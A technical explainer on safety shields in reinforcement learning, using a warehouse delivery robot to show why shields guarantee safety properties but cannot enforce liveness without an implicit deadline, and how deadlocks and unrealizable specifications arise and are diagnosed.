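# Why shields guarantee safety but not progress

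## What does a shield guarantee, and what are safety and liveness?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to behave. A shield is a second program that runs beside the agent and keeps it from taking any action that could break a formally stated rule. The idea comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves facts about systems mathematically. Shields are appealing because the rule holds both during and after training, however badly the agent performs. A standard shield does not guarantee that the agent will ever complete its task.

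At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's way of picking actions is its policy. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], the expected sum of discounted future rewards. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

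An agent does not know what an action does until it has tried it, so during training it will sometimes try a harmful one. Penalties make harmful choices rarer, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review for *Communications of the ACM*, points out that they do not rule them out, even in a fully trained agent. A shield prevents the agent from taking harmful actions.

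A shield can intervene at two points in the loop. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, even one whose policy no longer changes, but it can interfere with learning if the agent credits a reward to an action that the shield replaced. The designer of a post-shield also has to choose the replacement action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, mention using either a fixed safe action, such as braking or doing nothing, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. Both satisfy the safety rule, but only the second takes the task into account.

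To build a shield, an engineer needs a safety specification, which separates permitted from forbidden behaviour, and a model of the environment, which gives the possible consequences of each action. The model can be much coarser than the real environment, because the engineer may drop every feature that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues list the temperature and "the designated goal position" among the features to drop, so a shield built on such a model contains no information about where the drone should go. Even so, the model is the hardest part to build. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement learning research has made little use of shielding so far. They wrote a software library to connect shields with standard learning tools, and they name the model as the requirement that remains once the library is in place.

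### A delivery robot

The running example is a robot that carries parcels in a warehouse. It starts in an aisle, A, where it can wait, go forward to a crossing point B, enter a storeroom T, or take a ramp R. At B it can wait, go back to A, or cross to the delivery point G. Forklifts also use the crossing, and the robot crashes if it crosses when one is there. It sees whether the way is clear before it crosses. From G it returns to A for the next parcel. The storeroom has no exit, so a robot in T can only stay there. On the ramp, every action ends in a crash.

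The robot must never crash, and it should keep delivering parcels. Computer scientists call the first requirement a safety property and the second a liveness property, and both terms have exact definitions.

### Runs, histories and the two kinds of property

A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀a₀s₁a₁s₂…, and a history is a finite beginning of one. By convention, a process that stops repeats its last state forever. A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions of safety and liveness that the field still uses. Their definitions cover sequences of states alone, but the difference does not affect anything here.

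A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a history σᵢ such that

σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β.

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. For example, "the robot never crashes" is a safety property because any run that violates it has a first crash, and careful driving afterwards can't undo that crash.

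A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. P is a liveness property if

for every history α there is an infinite continuation β with αβ ∈ P.

The requirement "eventually deliver a parcel" can still be met no matter how long the robot has gone without delivering one, because the delivery could come next. A run violates it only if the whole run contains no delivery, so an observer can't point to any step as the violation.

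In the second definition, the continuation β may be any sequence we can write down, even one the building doesn't permit. A history that ends in T can therefore be continued with a delivery, although the robot can never actually deliver once it reaches T. This is why "eventually deliver" is still a liveness property. We need the model to determine whether a given robot in a given building can still meet that requirement, because the definition is only for classifying requirements.

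Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They illustrate this with the total correctness of a program, which combines partial correctness, the safety property that the program never stops with a wrong answer, and termination, the liveness property that it eventually stops. A program that loops forever satisfies partial correctness because it never stops with any answer.

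Engineers usually write such requirements in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time. The formula Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does, with ψ certain to come. From "until", Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the two operators that matter most here:

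- Fφ, "finally φ": φ holds now or at some later step.
- Gφ, "globally φ": φ holds now and at every later step, which is the same as ¬F¬φ.

Putting them together gives GFφ. At every step φ holds then or later, which means that φ holds infinitely often. The robot's safety rule is G ¬crash. Its task, if one parcel is enough, is F delivered, and if parcels keep coming it is GF delivered. A robot that delivers once and then parks in the aisle for ever satisfies the first of these tasks and fails the second. (The letter G unfortunately has two jobs, as an operator in formulas and as the delivery point on the map. In formulas, "delivered" means that the robot is at the delivery point.)

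### The safety game and the shield rule

A shield has to look ahead, because once a robot is on the ramp, it is too late to prevent the crash. The standard way to compute how far ahead the shield must look is with a two-player game.

In each round of this safety game, the environment moves first. In the warehouse, it decides whether a forklift stands on the crossing. The agent sees this and picks an action. The current state s, the environment's choice e and the agent's action a determine the next state, δ(s, e, a). The agent wins if the play stays in safe states forever. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds W by starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing those from which the agent cannot guarantee that the next state is still in the set.

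The robot's safe states are A, B, G, T and R, because no crash has occurred in any of them. W excludes R because every action there leads to a crash. It includes the others because the robot can wait at A and T, wait at B for the forklift to leave, and return to A from G. So W = {A, B, G, T}. The storeroom is in W, like the delivery point, because the game's only requirement is to avoid crashes and nothing in the storeroom can cause one.

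The shield then follows a single rule: allow an action if its successor lies in the winning region W. In symbols, the set of allowed actions in state s, after the environment has chosen e, is

{ a | δ(s, e, a) ∈ W }.

| Robot at | Action | Successor | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wait | A | allows |
| A | go forward | B | allows |
| A | enter the storeroom | T | allows |
| A | take the ramp | R | blocks |
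| B | wait | B | allows |
| B | go back | A | allows |
| B | cross, way clear | G | allows |
| B | cross, forklift there | crash | blocks |
| G | return | A | allows |
| T | stay | T | allows |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out per second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but opening the valve at that level could bring the tank to 100 litres after three seconds of full inflow with no outflow, and the valve could not close in time.

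The order of moves can affect whether a shield allows progress. Könighofer and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the agent commits to an action before the environment responds. If the robot had to cross without first seeing whether the way was clear, the environment could always move a forklift into its path. The shield would then block every crossing, so even a correct shield would keep the robot from reaching its delivery point.

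With the rule in hand, consider three runs:

- The robot waits at A for ever. Each step leads from A to A, and A is in W.
- The robot goes forward to B, back to A, forward to B, and so on without end. Both places are in W.
- The robot enters the storeroom and stays. T is in W, so the shield allows both the entry and every step after it.

None of the three runs contains a crash or a delivery, so they all satisfy G ¬crash but fail both F delivered and GF delivered. The shield never intervenes in these runs, or in one where a robot keeps shuttling between A, B and G and crosses only when the way is clear.

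This happens even when W is computed correctly. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) states the standard guarantee as a proposition: under a shield, every run that any policy can produce is safe. The guarantee is useful because it covers every policy, including those of agents that nobody understands or that are only partly trained, but this means it also covers the policy "always wait". The same paper defines the most permissive shield, which allows in each state every action that some correct shield would allow. The rule above yields exactly this shield, which therefore allows a good deal of idleness.

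### What the inventors promised

Georgescu and colleagues trace shields back to the simplex architecture, an older design in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one. The method for computing a shield from a logical specification comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which developed it for hardware. *Shield Synthesis* considers a circuit design too complex to verify in full, and proposes attaching a small component that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical properties. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a misbehaving program or delay its actions until they had proved harmless, but a hardware shield has to respond immediately and cannot pause the circuit.

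The shields of Bloem and colleagues guarantee correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the design and shield together always satisfy the critical properties. Minimum interference means that the shield departs from the design's output only when it must, and then as little as possible. To make this precise, Bloem and colleagues measure how far the shield's output deviates from the design's and how severe the design's violation is, and they require that the deviation never exceed the severity. The shield therefore cannot change the output before a violation by the design has become unavoidable.

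Their traffic-light example shows why they needed the second promise, minimum interference. A controller runs the lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads may never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red before green switches from one road to the other. A component that ignored the controller and always showed red to everyone would satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues explicitly exclude it, because the controller presumably does useful things that the three rules do not cover, and the shield should preserve them. Minimum interference preserves the controller's useful behaviour but cannot add any. If the controller itself always shows red in both directions, it breaks no rule, and the shield passes its output along.

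Alshiekh and colleagues extended both guarantees to learning agents. They proved that their shields enforce the specification whenever the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shields forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. They also presented it as an advantage of the method that the shield handles safety and correctness while the learner handles convergence and optimality. In their example of a self-driving car, the shield enforces the traffic rules (keep to the correct lane, stop at red lights, obey the speed limit). The learner is responsible for reaching the destination, doing so quickly, and driving smoothly.

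Könighofer and colleagues draw the same boundary in their 2025 review. They write that an agent under a shield with absolute guarantees will never violate the critical specification, in training or in use, and that it acts as if the shield were absent as long as it attempts nothing unsafe. The specification is independent of what the agent is trying to learn, which maintains "a clear separation between an agent's safety and performance". In their demonstration, a drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to ram it. The shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed. So a shield can help with the task, but the incentive to deliver came from the reward function, which rewarded reaching the goal and gave a small penalty for every step.

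A shield guarantees safety only relative to its model, so if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Some systems also cannot be made absolutely safe. A drone, for example, cannot rule out every collision when other aircraft fly erratically. Engineers then build shields that tolerate a small risk, typically by allowing an action if the danger would stay below a threshold provided the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. But the agent may not act that safely afterwards, and the total risk can then exceed the threshold. If the limit is a 10% chance of an accident over four steps, and one action carries a 10% risk each time, the shield can approve that action at every step, because caution afterwards would keep the added risk at 10%. An agent that takes it four times in a row has about a 34% chance of an accident. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic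 Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once some risk is acceptable, a shield cannot in general both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. The robot's shield enforces absolute safety, and a shield of that kind can do both.

Neither promise covers delivery. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* briefly discusses properties beyond safety, such as a drone eventually reaching its destination. It classes this as a liveness property and says that a shield can ensure it under certain assumptions, for instance about how the agent explores. Without such assumptions, the shield would have to force particular actions on the agent, and it is difficult to decide when to do so.

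## Why can a shield block bad actions but not force good ones?

A shield can force an action by blocking all the others. If it blocks waiting, the storeroom and the ramp, for example, the robot has to leave A for the crossing. But the requirement "eventually deliver a parcel" sets no deadline for leaving, so it doesn't determine when the shield should do this.

### A late delivery is never a violation

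Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that no history can violate, and they argue that a looser definition would not work. If some history ruled out the good thing whatever came next, that history would itself be a bad thing, and a property that forbids it would be partly a safety property.

If the task is F delivered, an observer can confirm success at the first delivery. If the task is GF delivered, the observer can never confirm success or failure, because a robot that has made a thousand deliveries may never make another, and one that has idled for a thousand steps may start delivering and never stop.

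Forklifts don't change the next few arguments, so assume for now that the crossing is always clear. Suppose an engineer attaches a shield to enforce GF delivered, and the shield must also satisfy minimal interference, so it may intervene only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. If the robot waits at A, it can still go forward and cross afterwards, so the shield may not intervene. The same is true after every wait, so if the robot keeps waiting, the shield never intervenes and the robot never delivers.

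With a safety property, the shield cannot keep postponing its intervention. It has to block the ramp at the step when the robot picks it, because it cannot do so later.

This shield would block one action for the sake of delivery, which is entering the storeroom. The shield's model includes the storeroom, and a robot that enters it can never deliver again. But "stay where a delivery is still possible" is a safety property, because a robot that breaks it does so at a definite step, and a robot can satisfy it by waiting at A forever without making a delivery.

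Shield designers who accept this delay argument usually aim for a weaker goal. They assume that the agent makes progress on its own and design the shield's corrections to preserve that progress.

### Letting the shield take over

The delay argument depends on minimal interference. Without that requirement, a shield can enforce delivery by playing a winning strategy itself. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard strategy for reaching a set of states. It starts with the target set, here {G}, and repeatedly adds every state from which the agent can enter the set in one step whatever the environment does, until there are no more to add. In the warehouse, B is added first, then A, while T and R are never added. From each added state, the robot moves to one that was in the set earlier, so it gets closer to the goal with every move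 and arrives in at most as many steps as the model has states. For repeated deliveries, it restarts the strategy after each one.

As a shield, this strategy allows only one action in each state: forward at A, cross at B, return at G. The robot never crashes and delivers on every third step, but the agent has nothing left to decide. It may have learned to save its battery or to wait until a second parcel is ready, but this can't affect what the robot does, so the engineer could remove the agent without changing any run. The inventors of shields ruled out a traffic-light component that shows red to everyone because it ignored the controller. A shield that plays the whole strategy ignores the agent just as completely, even though the robot makes its deliveries.

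Alpern and Schneider note that people prove safety with an invariant, which stays true at every step, and liveness with a quantity that can't keep falling forever. The ordinary shield rule maintains the invariant that the next state lies in the winning region. To force a delivery, the shield must also make some quantity fall, and the takeover strategy does this by reducing the distance to G.

A less drastic shield could leave the robot alone for ten steps and take over only if it has not delivered by then. This also guarantees delivery, and the agent keeps some freedom, but the choice of ten steps over eleven is arbitrary. A shield can guarantee safety while otherwise leaving the agent as free as possible, but generally no shield can do the same for delivery.

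### Why progress has no most permissive shield

In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) call one strategy at least as permissive as another if it allows every run that the other allows. Their strategies may allow several moves at once, as a pre-shield does, and may depend on the whole history. In safety games, the shield rule "stay in the winning region" needs no memory, and it is the most permissive winning strategy because no winning strategy can leave that region.

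We can define a family of filters for the delivery task, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, that all block the storeroom and the ramp. Fₙ also allows the robot n spare steps per delivery, which the agent can use as it likes. Waiting uses one spare step, and going back from B to A uses two, because the robot has to come forward again. When the spare steps run out, Fₙ allows only the direct route. F₀, which allows no spare steps, is the takeover shield.

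| Filter | Spare steps per delivery | Longest time from A to G | Every allowed run delivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₀ | 0 | 2 steps | yes |
| F₃ | 3 | 5 steps | yes |
| F₁₀₀ | 100 | 102 steps | yes |
| A filter that allows whatever some Fₙ allows | unlimited | unlimited | no |

Each filter in the family enforces GF delivered, and each allows more than the one before. A most permissive filter would have to allow everything that any of them allows. After k waits at A, the filter F₍ₖ₊₁₎ still allows another wait, so the most permissive filter would have to allow it too. This holds for every k, so the most permissive filter would allow the robot to wait forever and would not enforce delivery.

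Bernet and colleagues prove that no most permissive winning strategy exists in any parity game, a general class that includes Büchi objectives, unless the game is equivalent to a safety game. Suppose that some infinite run P stays inside the winning region but fails the objective, as waiting at A does. Some winning strategy allows any given finite beginning of P, because the agent can follow P to that point, still inside the winning region, and then switch to a strategy that wins from there. A most permissive winning strategy would therefore allow every finite beginning of P. But a strategy that allows every finite beginning of a run also allows the whole run, so it would allow P and would not be winning. A most permissive winning strategy can therefore exist only if every run that stays inside the winning region succeeds, in which case staying in the region is the whole task.

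They also give this as one reason the theory of discrete controllers, a branch of control engineering with the same aims as shielding, focuses on safety games.

### Settling for less than the most

Bernet and colleagues respond by weakening the requirement. They call a winning strategy permissive if it allows every behaviour of every memoryless winning strategy, meaning one whose moves depend only on the current state. They show that a permissive strategy always exists and that their algorithm finds one within the best time bound then known for the simpler problem of deciding who wins.

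The algorithm turns the parity game into a safety game by adding counters. A Büchi objective needs only one counter, which tracks how many states the play has visited since it last reached the goal. The agent loses if the count exceeds the number of non-goal states in the model. A memoryless winning strategy always stays within this limit. Otherwise, a play could visit some state twice without reaching the goal in between, and because a memoryless strategy offers the same moves each time, the play could repeat that loop forever and never reach the goal.

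The warehouse model has five states other than G: A, B, T, R and the crash. The construction therefore sets a deadline of five steps, letting the robot pass through at most five such states between deliveries. The direct route uses two, A and B, which leaves three spare steps, so the resulting filter is F₃. The deadline comes from the size of the map, not from anything about parcels, so an engineer who drew the aisle as two states instead of one would get a different filter.

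The weaker definition is also very easy to satisfy here. The robot's only memoryless winning strategy is to go straight to G every time, because a memoryless robot that waits once at A waits there forever. Even the takeover shield F₀ therefore counts as permissive. The definition is harder to satisfy in models with several routes to the goal, because a permissive strategy has to allow every direct route.

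Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann (2012), in *Down the Borel Hierarchy*, extend the approach to Muller games, in which the winner depends on exactly which states the play visits infinitely often, and memoryless strategies may not be enough to win. They keep a score for each set of states that would count as a win for the opponent. The score is the number of times the play has visited every state in the set since it last left the set. The agent can win the original game exactly when it can keep all these scores below three, which is a safety requirement. For a game with n states, the new safety game can have up to (n!)³ states, or 1,728,000 for n = 5. Here too, replacing "infinitely often" with a fixed limit makes a most permissive strategy possible, in this case the most general strategy among those that keep the scores below three.

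Bouyer and colleagues instead measure permissiveness. A strategy incurs a penalty each time it blocks a move, and its overall penalty is the long-run average per step in the worst run it allows. A lower overall penalty means a more permissive strategy. A winning strategy with the lowest overall penalty always exists, even for parity objectives. Deciding whether some strategy stays below a given overall penalty is in the complexity class NP ∩ coNP, as is deciding the winner of a parity game.

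Their example resembles the waiting robot. A player must leave a state again and again but wants to block the option of staying there as rarely as possible. Each block carries a penalty of 2. The player blocks once every k moves and lets k grow with the number of visits to the goal, so the average penalty falls to zero. In the warehouse, the corresponding filter would give the robot n spare steps after its n-th delivery. It would block almost nothing on average apart from the storeroom and the ramp, which any filter for this task has to block every time. Every run would still contain infinitely many deliveries.

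The filter needs unlimited memory because it has to count the deliveries, and the gaps between them can grow without end. The measure is also coarse. A filter that gives n² spare steps after the n-th delivery has the same average penalty and allows many more runs. Bouyer and colleagues' measure therefore ranks many different filters as equally good and doesn't identify the missing most permissive one.

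Even for safety, there is no most permissive shield when the guarantee is a bound on the probability of an accident. Heck and colleagues instead propose saturated shields, which cannot allow any further policy without breaking the bound. A model generally has many of these. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) also let the agent choose how to divide the permitted risk among the possible next states. They prove that, under mild assumptions, an agent can then match the return of any safe policy up to a small error.

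### Every guarantee of this kind contains a deadline

Each construction above uses a number, whether of spare steps, states or points. A short derivation shows that a filter can't avoid using one.

Let a filter be any rule f that looks at the history h, including what the environment has just done, and returns a non-empty set f(h) of allowed actions. The filter may have unlimited memory, a perfect model and any amount of computing power. It allows a run s₀a₀s₁a₁s₂… if

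aᵢ ∈ f(s₀a₀…sᵢ) for every i.

If the filter doesn't allow a run, the run contains a first forbidden action, and every other run that begins the same way contains that action too. This is precisely the definition of a safety property. Whatever its designer had in mind, then, a filter always enforces a safety property. The argument covers post-shields as well. After each history, some set of actions can result from the agent's proposal and the shield's correction, and that set plays the part of f(h). (If the shield remembers earlier proposals, they count as part of the history.)

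Computer security has a matching result. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the rules that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as saying that only safety properties can be enforced this way. Other researchers later found that more powerful monitors can enforce more rules. For instance, a monitor that can hold back a program's actions can delay a purchase until the payment is complete, then release the whole transaction at once. A robot can't save up its movements like this, and its shield has to let it do something at every step.

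A filter guarantees delivery only if it enforces a safety property that every run without a delivery violates. Such a property also excludes some successful runs, at least in a building where the robot can put off the delivery without making it impossible. Alpern and Schneider explain why using topology. Two runs are close if they share a long history, and safety properties are the closed sets, which contain every run that their members come arbitrarily close to. As n grows, the runs "wait n times, then deliver" come arbitrarily close to "wait forever". A filter that excludes waiting forever must therefore also exclude the successful runs "wait n times, then deliver" from some n onwards.

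We can use König's lemma, a basic fact about infinite trees, to work out how long a delivery can take under a filter that guarantees it. The lemma is that a tree with infinitely many nodes, each with finitely many children, contains an infinite path. The path starts at the root and continues at each step to a child with infinitely many nodes below it. Such a child always exists, because if each of a node's finitely many children had finitely many descendants, the node would too.

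Now suppose that every run allowed by the filter contains a delivery.

1. Collect all the allowed histories in which the robot has not yet delivered. They form a tree, because removing the last step from such a history leaves another one.
2. Each history has finitely many children, since the agent and the environment have finitely many choices per step.
3. If there were no common limit on the time to the first delivery, the tree would contain histories of every length and so would be infinite.
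4. By König's lemma it would then contain an infinite path. This path is a run that never delivers, and the filter allows it, because it allows all of its histories.
5. That contradicts the assumption, so there is a number N such that every allowed run delivers within N steps.

For F₃, N is 5. So any filter that guarantees "eventually" also guarantees "within N steps" for some N, even if its designer never chose N and doesn't know its value. The filter provides a bounded-liveness guarantee, which is a safety property.

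The derivation requires that the agent have only finitely many choices at each step. If the agent could start by naming any whole number, and the filter then allowed it that many spare steps, every run would still deliver, but no single number of steps N would be enough for all of them.

It also needs care once the forklifts return. If a forklift may occupy the crossing forever, no filter can guarantee a delivery, so the engineer has to make an environment assumption. Suppose forklifts never occupy the crossing for more than three rounds in a row. Their moves then only add branches to the tree, and the bound for F₀ rises from two steps to five, since the robot may have to wait three rounds at B. If the engineer assumes only that the crossing always clears eventually, there is no bound, because even a robot that never wastes a step may wait at B for any length of time. The tree still contains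 the infinite path from step 4, but the crossing never clears on that path, so the assumption excludes it. The guarantee then has no deadline because the environment assumption is itself a liveness property.

For repeated deliveries, the same argument applies after every history h. Every allowed run must contain another delivery after h, so there is a bound N(h) on how long that delivery can take, which may depend on h. Under the filter that grants n spare steps after the n-th delivery, the limit on each gap is fixed when the gap begins, but no single number bounds all the gaps. If the model and the filter's memory are both finite, a single bound does exist, because only finitely many combinations of state and memory can occur and the largest of their bounds applies after every history.

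A filter that guarantees delivery for every agent and in every run therefore needs a deadline, which the engineer may prefer to choose openly. Avoiding a deadline means weakening the guarantee. One way is to have the robot choose at random among the allowed actions. A suitable kind of random choice is almost certain to be fair, meaning that the robot repeatedly takes every option that keeps coming up, so the probability of waiting forever may be zero. Delivery then has probability one, although the filter still allows a run without it. The engineer can also rely on the agent. Strategy templates do this in part, by listing actions that the agent should take repeatedly and leaving the timing to it. The standard shield relies on the agent entirely, so the robot delivers only if its own policy makes it do so.

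## When does a shield leave the agent no allowed action?

The derivation above relies on the shield always allowing at least one action. If it allows none, the agent is deadlocked and cannot make progress. A shield computed correctly from a safety game never causes a deadlock, but in practice shields can depart from that computation in several ways.

### Why the winning region contains no deadlock

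The removal algorithm that computes the winning region W works in rounds. For the warehouse robot, it goes as follows:

1. Start with {A, B, G, T, R}, the places where no crash has occurred.
2. Check whether each place has an action that keeps the robot in the set. Only the ramp R has none, so remove R.
3. Check the remaining places again, because the removal may have cost one of them its last safe action. A has lost the ramp, but the robot can still wait there, and nothing has changed at B, G or T. The algorithm stops at W = {A, B, G, T}.

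Other buildings need more rounds. Suppose the robot had to cross a landing to reach the ramp and couldn't turn back or wait there. The landing would pass the first check, because R is still in the set then, but fail the second.

When the algorithm stops, the following invariant holds:

for every state s in W and every environment choice e, there is an action a with δ(s, e, a) ∈ W.

Every state in W, the set of states the algorithm keeps, has at least one action that stays in W, because the algorithm removes any state without one. The shield allows exactly these actions, so a robot in W always has an allowed action, and its next state is also in W. By induction, a robot that starts in W never reaches a deadlock. If the starting state is not in W, no correct shield exists, and the engineer learns this before the robot moves.

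*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives an efficient version of the algorithm. It keeps a list of states that have no safe action. It repeatedly takes a state off the list, deletes every action that could lead there, and adds any state that has just lost its last action. It must stop because it can delete each action only once in each state. For an ordinary safety game, the running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

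### How deadlocks arise in practice

The simplest mistake is to check only whether the next state is safe, instead of whether it is in the winning region. The robot has not crashed when it reaches R, so a shield that checks only the next state lets it take the ramp and then has to block every action at R.

Cano and colleagues describe a similar problem for a car near a wall. A parked car is safe there, but a car that arrives too fast cannot brake in time. A shield that receives only the car's position can't distinguish these cases. They therefore compute the winning region over short histories of positions, which determine speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes). Limits on the k-th of these quantities require a memory of k past positions, and they prove that a shorter memory is not always enough. The extra memory slows the computation. On a 40-by-40 grid with limits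 on all three quantities, the standard construction took 39.7 seconds and their improved version took 1.9 seconds. On one 540-by-120 grid with a further limit on how fast the jerk changes, none of their methods finished within a minute.

Deadlocks can also arise because the agent doesn't know exactly where it is. Suppose a robot knows only that it is in one of two similar side aisles, and it cannot wait because a forklift is approaching from behind. In one aisle the only safe exit is on the left, and in the other it is on the right. No single action is safe in both aisles, so a shield that allows only actions that are safe in every possible position blocks every action.

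Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that shields which only avoid bad states may deadlock when the agent can't fully observe the state. Their definition of a shield requires every allowed action to keep the agent in the winning region, so a shield that allows no actions satisfies it. They instead use shields that also keep a path to the goal open.

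An engineer can run the removal algorithm on sets of possible positions instead of single positions. It would then remove the pair of side aisles and block the actions that could lead the robot into this uncertainty. However, n states have up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, more than a million for n = 20. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, therefore developed a faster method, which finds a large winning region for reaching a goal safely, but not necessarily the largest one. An incomplete region needs a separate check for deadlocks, because the agent may have to leave it to succeed. For example, the robot's safe winning region includes B, G and T, but a shield that kept the robot inside {B, G, T} would deadlock at G, where the only action leads to A.

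The invariant also covers only the environment choices in the model. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against bad states remains correct if the model contains every transition that really occurs, even if it also contains some that never do. If a forklift can push the robot from A onto the ramp and the model omits this, the robot may end up at R with no allowed action. A broken environment assumption also causes the deadlock in a mine pump experiment by Georgescu and colleagues. Engineers can guard against this by adding more possible events to the model, but each addition can shrink the winning region. If the model included forklifts pushing the robot onto the ramp from anywhere, the region would be empty.

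Shields that tolerate a small risk can reach a deadlock even with a perfect model. Suppose the limit is 5%, and an action has a 4% chance of putting the robot on the ramp but is otherwise harmless. The shield allows it. If the robot does end up on the ramp, every action there has a risk of 100%, so the shield blocks them all.

### Checking realizability before deployment

When a shield enforces several rules at once, there may be no action that satisfies all of them. Suppose the shield already enforces "never crash", and the engineer adds a second rule to stop the robot from going round in circles. The new rule forbids the robot from being anywhere it was in the previous two steps. If the crossing is always clear, the robot can obey both rules by repeating A, B, G. But if a forklift is on the crossing when the robot reaches B, the robot has no allowed action. Waiting at B or going back to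 A would break the new rule, and crossing would cause a crash.

Logicians call these two rules satisfiable, because some run obeys both, but not realizable, because the robot can't guarantee that it will obey both no matter what the environment does. In a small warehouse, the removal algorithm can determine whether the rules are realizable, provided the states include the recent history. It can't check every state individually if positions, speeds and steering angles vary continuously.

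Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a check for this case. They call a shield proper if it can always return an action that satisfies the rules. Formally, the shield is a function ζ that takes the agent's proposed action a, the current observation o and the shield's own memory h. It is proper if

φ(ζ(a, o, h), o, h) holds for every a, o and h,

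where φ stands for the safety rules. The check takes place before deployment. It treats the observation and the memory as moves of an opponent and asks whether the shield always has an answer. If so, the shield leaves acceptable actions alone and replaces any other with the closest action that satisfies the rules.

Kim and colleagues write the rules in an extension of temporal logic that can compare real numbers. In general, a realizability check for this logic may run forever, because a formula can refer back through any number of earlier values. They prove that the check always finishes if the dynamics are predictable enough that the current state and action determine every future value the rules need. They can then include a rule against loops like the robot's, as long as the rule divides the space into finitely many regions and forbids returning to a region for a fixed number of steps.

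In the main test, a robot has to reach a target without a map, using a laser scanner to measure the distance to nearby obstacles. The starting point, target and obstacles change in every episode. Without a shield, the trained robot reached the target in 98.1% of episodes and collided in 1.2%, and further training never brought collisions down to zero. In the other test, several agents move in a shared continuous space. One configuration of the shield was unrealizable even though it never failed in 500 episodes. A long run without failures can't replace the realizability check, because the check covers every observation that the specification permits, including some that may never come up in testing.

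### Finding out why a shield is unrealizable

If the check fails, the engineer needs to know which rule or assumption to change. The environment's complete winning strategy contains the answer, but it is often too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search instead for the shortest sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. In their introductory example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system answers with a whole number y. There are two rules:

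- If x is below 2, then y must be above 1 at the next step.
- If x is at least 2, then y must be below x at the same step.

The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to be both above 1 and below 2. To find this sequence, the method writes out the rules for one step, then two, and so on. For two steps it asks whether

∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁),

that is, whether the environment has two moves that break the rules whatever the system answers. Here φ₀ and φ₁ are the rules written out for each step. The search always finds a shortest explanation of this kind, if there is one within the length limit, because it tries shorter sequences first.

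In the warehouse, an explanation would be "a forklift stands on the crossing for two steps". Whatever the robot does, it breaks a rule by its second move. The engineer could change the rule to let the robot wait at B, or assume that the crossing is clear whenever the robot arrives. Changing the rule is safer, because with the assumption the robot would have no guarantee whenever a forklift was in the way.

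Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting to what the system does. Rodríguez and colleagues call an explanation conditional if it includes such reactions and unconditional if it is a fixed sequence of moves. In their example, a drone must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. An unconditional explanation shows that the modelled wind is so strong that no manoeuvre can save the drone. A conditional one shows the wind pushing the drone one way and then, after the drone has recovered, pushing it harder the other way. From this, the engineer can see that the model permits unrealistically sudden changes of wind, which a better environment assumption could exclude.

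Conditional explanations take much longer to find than fixed sequences. On a set of industrial specifications, the faster version of the method searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Searches for conditional explanations of up to 10 steps took about 6 to 90 minutes. But a search for fixed sequences can miss a fault. Every unrealizable safety specification has a conditional explanation of some finite length, because any violation of a safety property can be detected after finitely many steps.

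### What to do when no action is allowed

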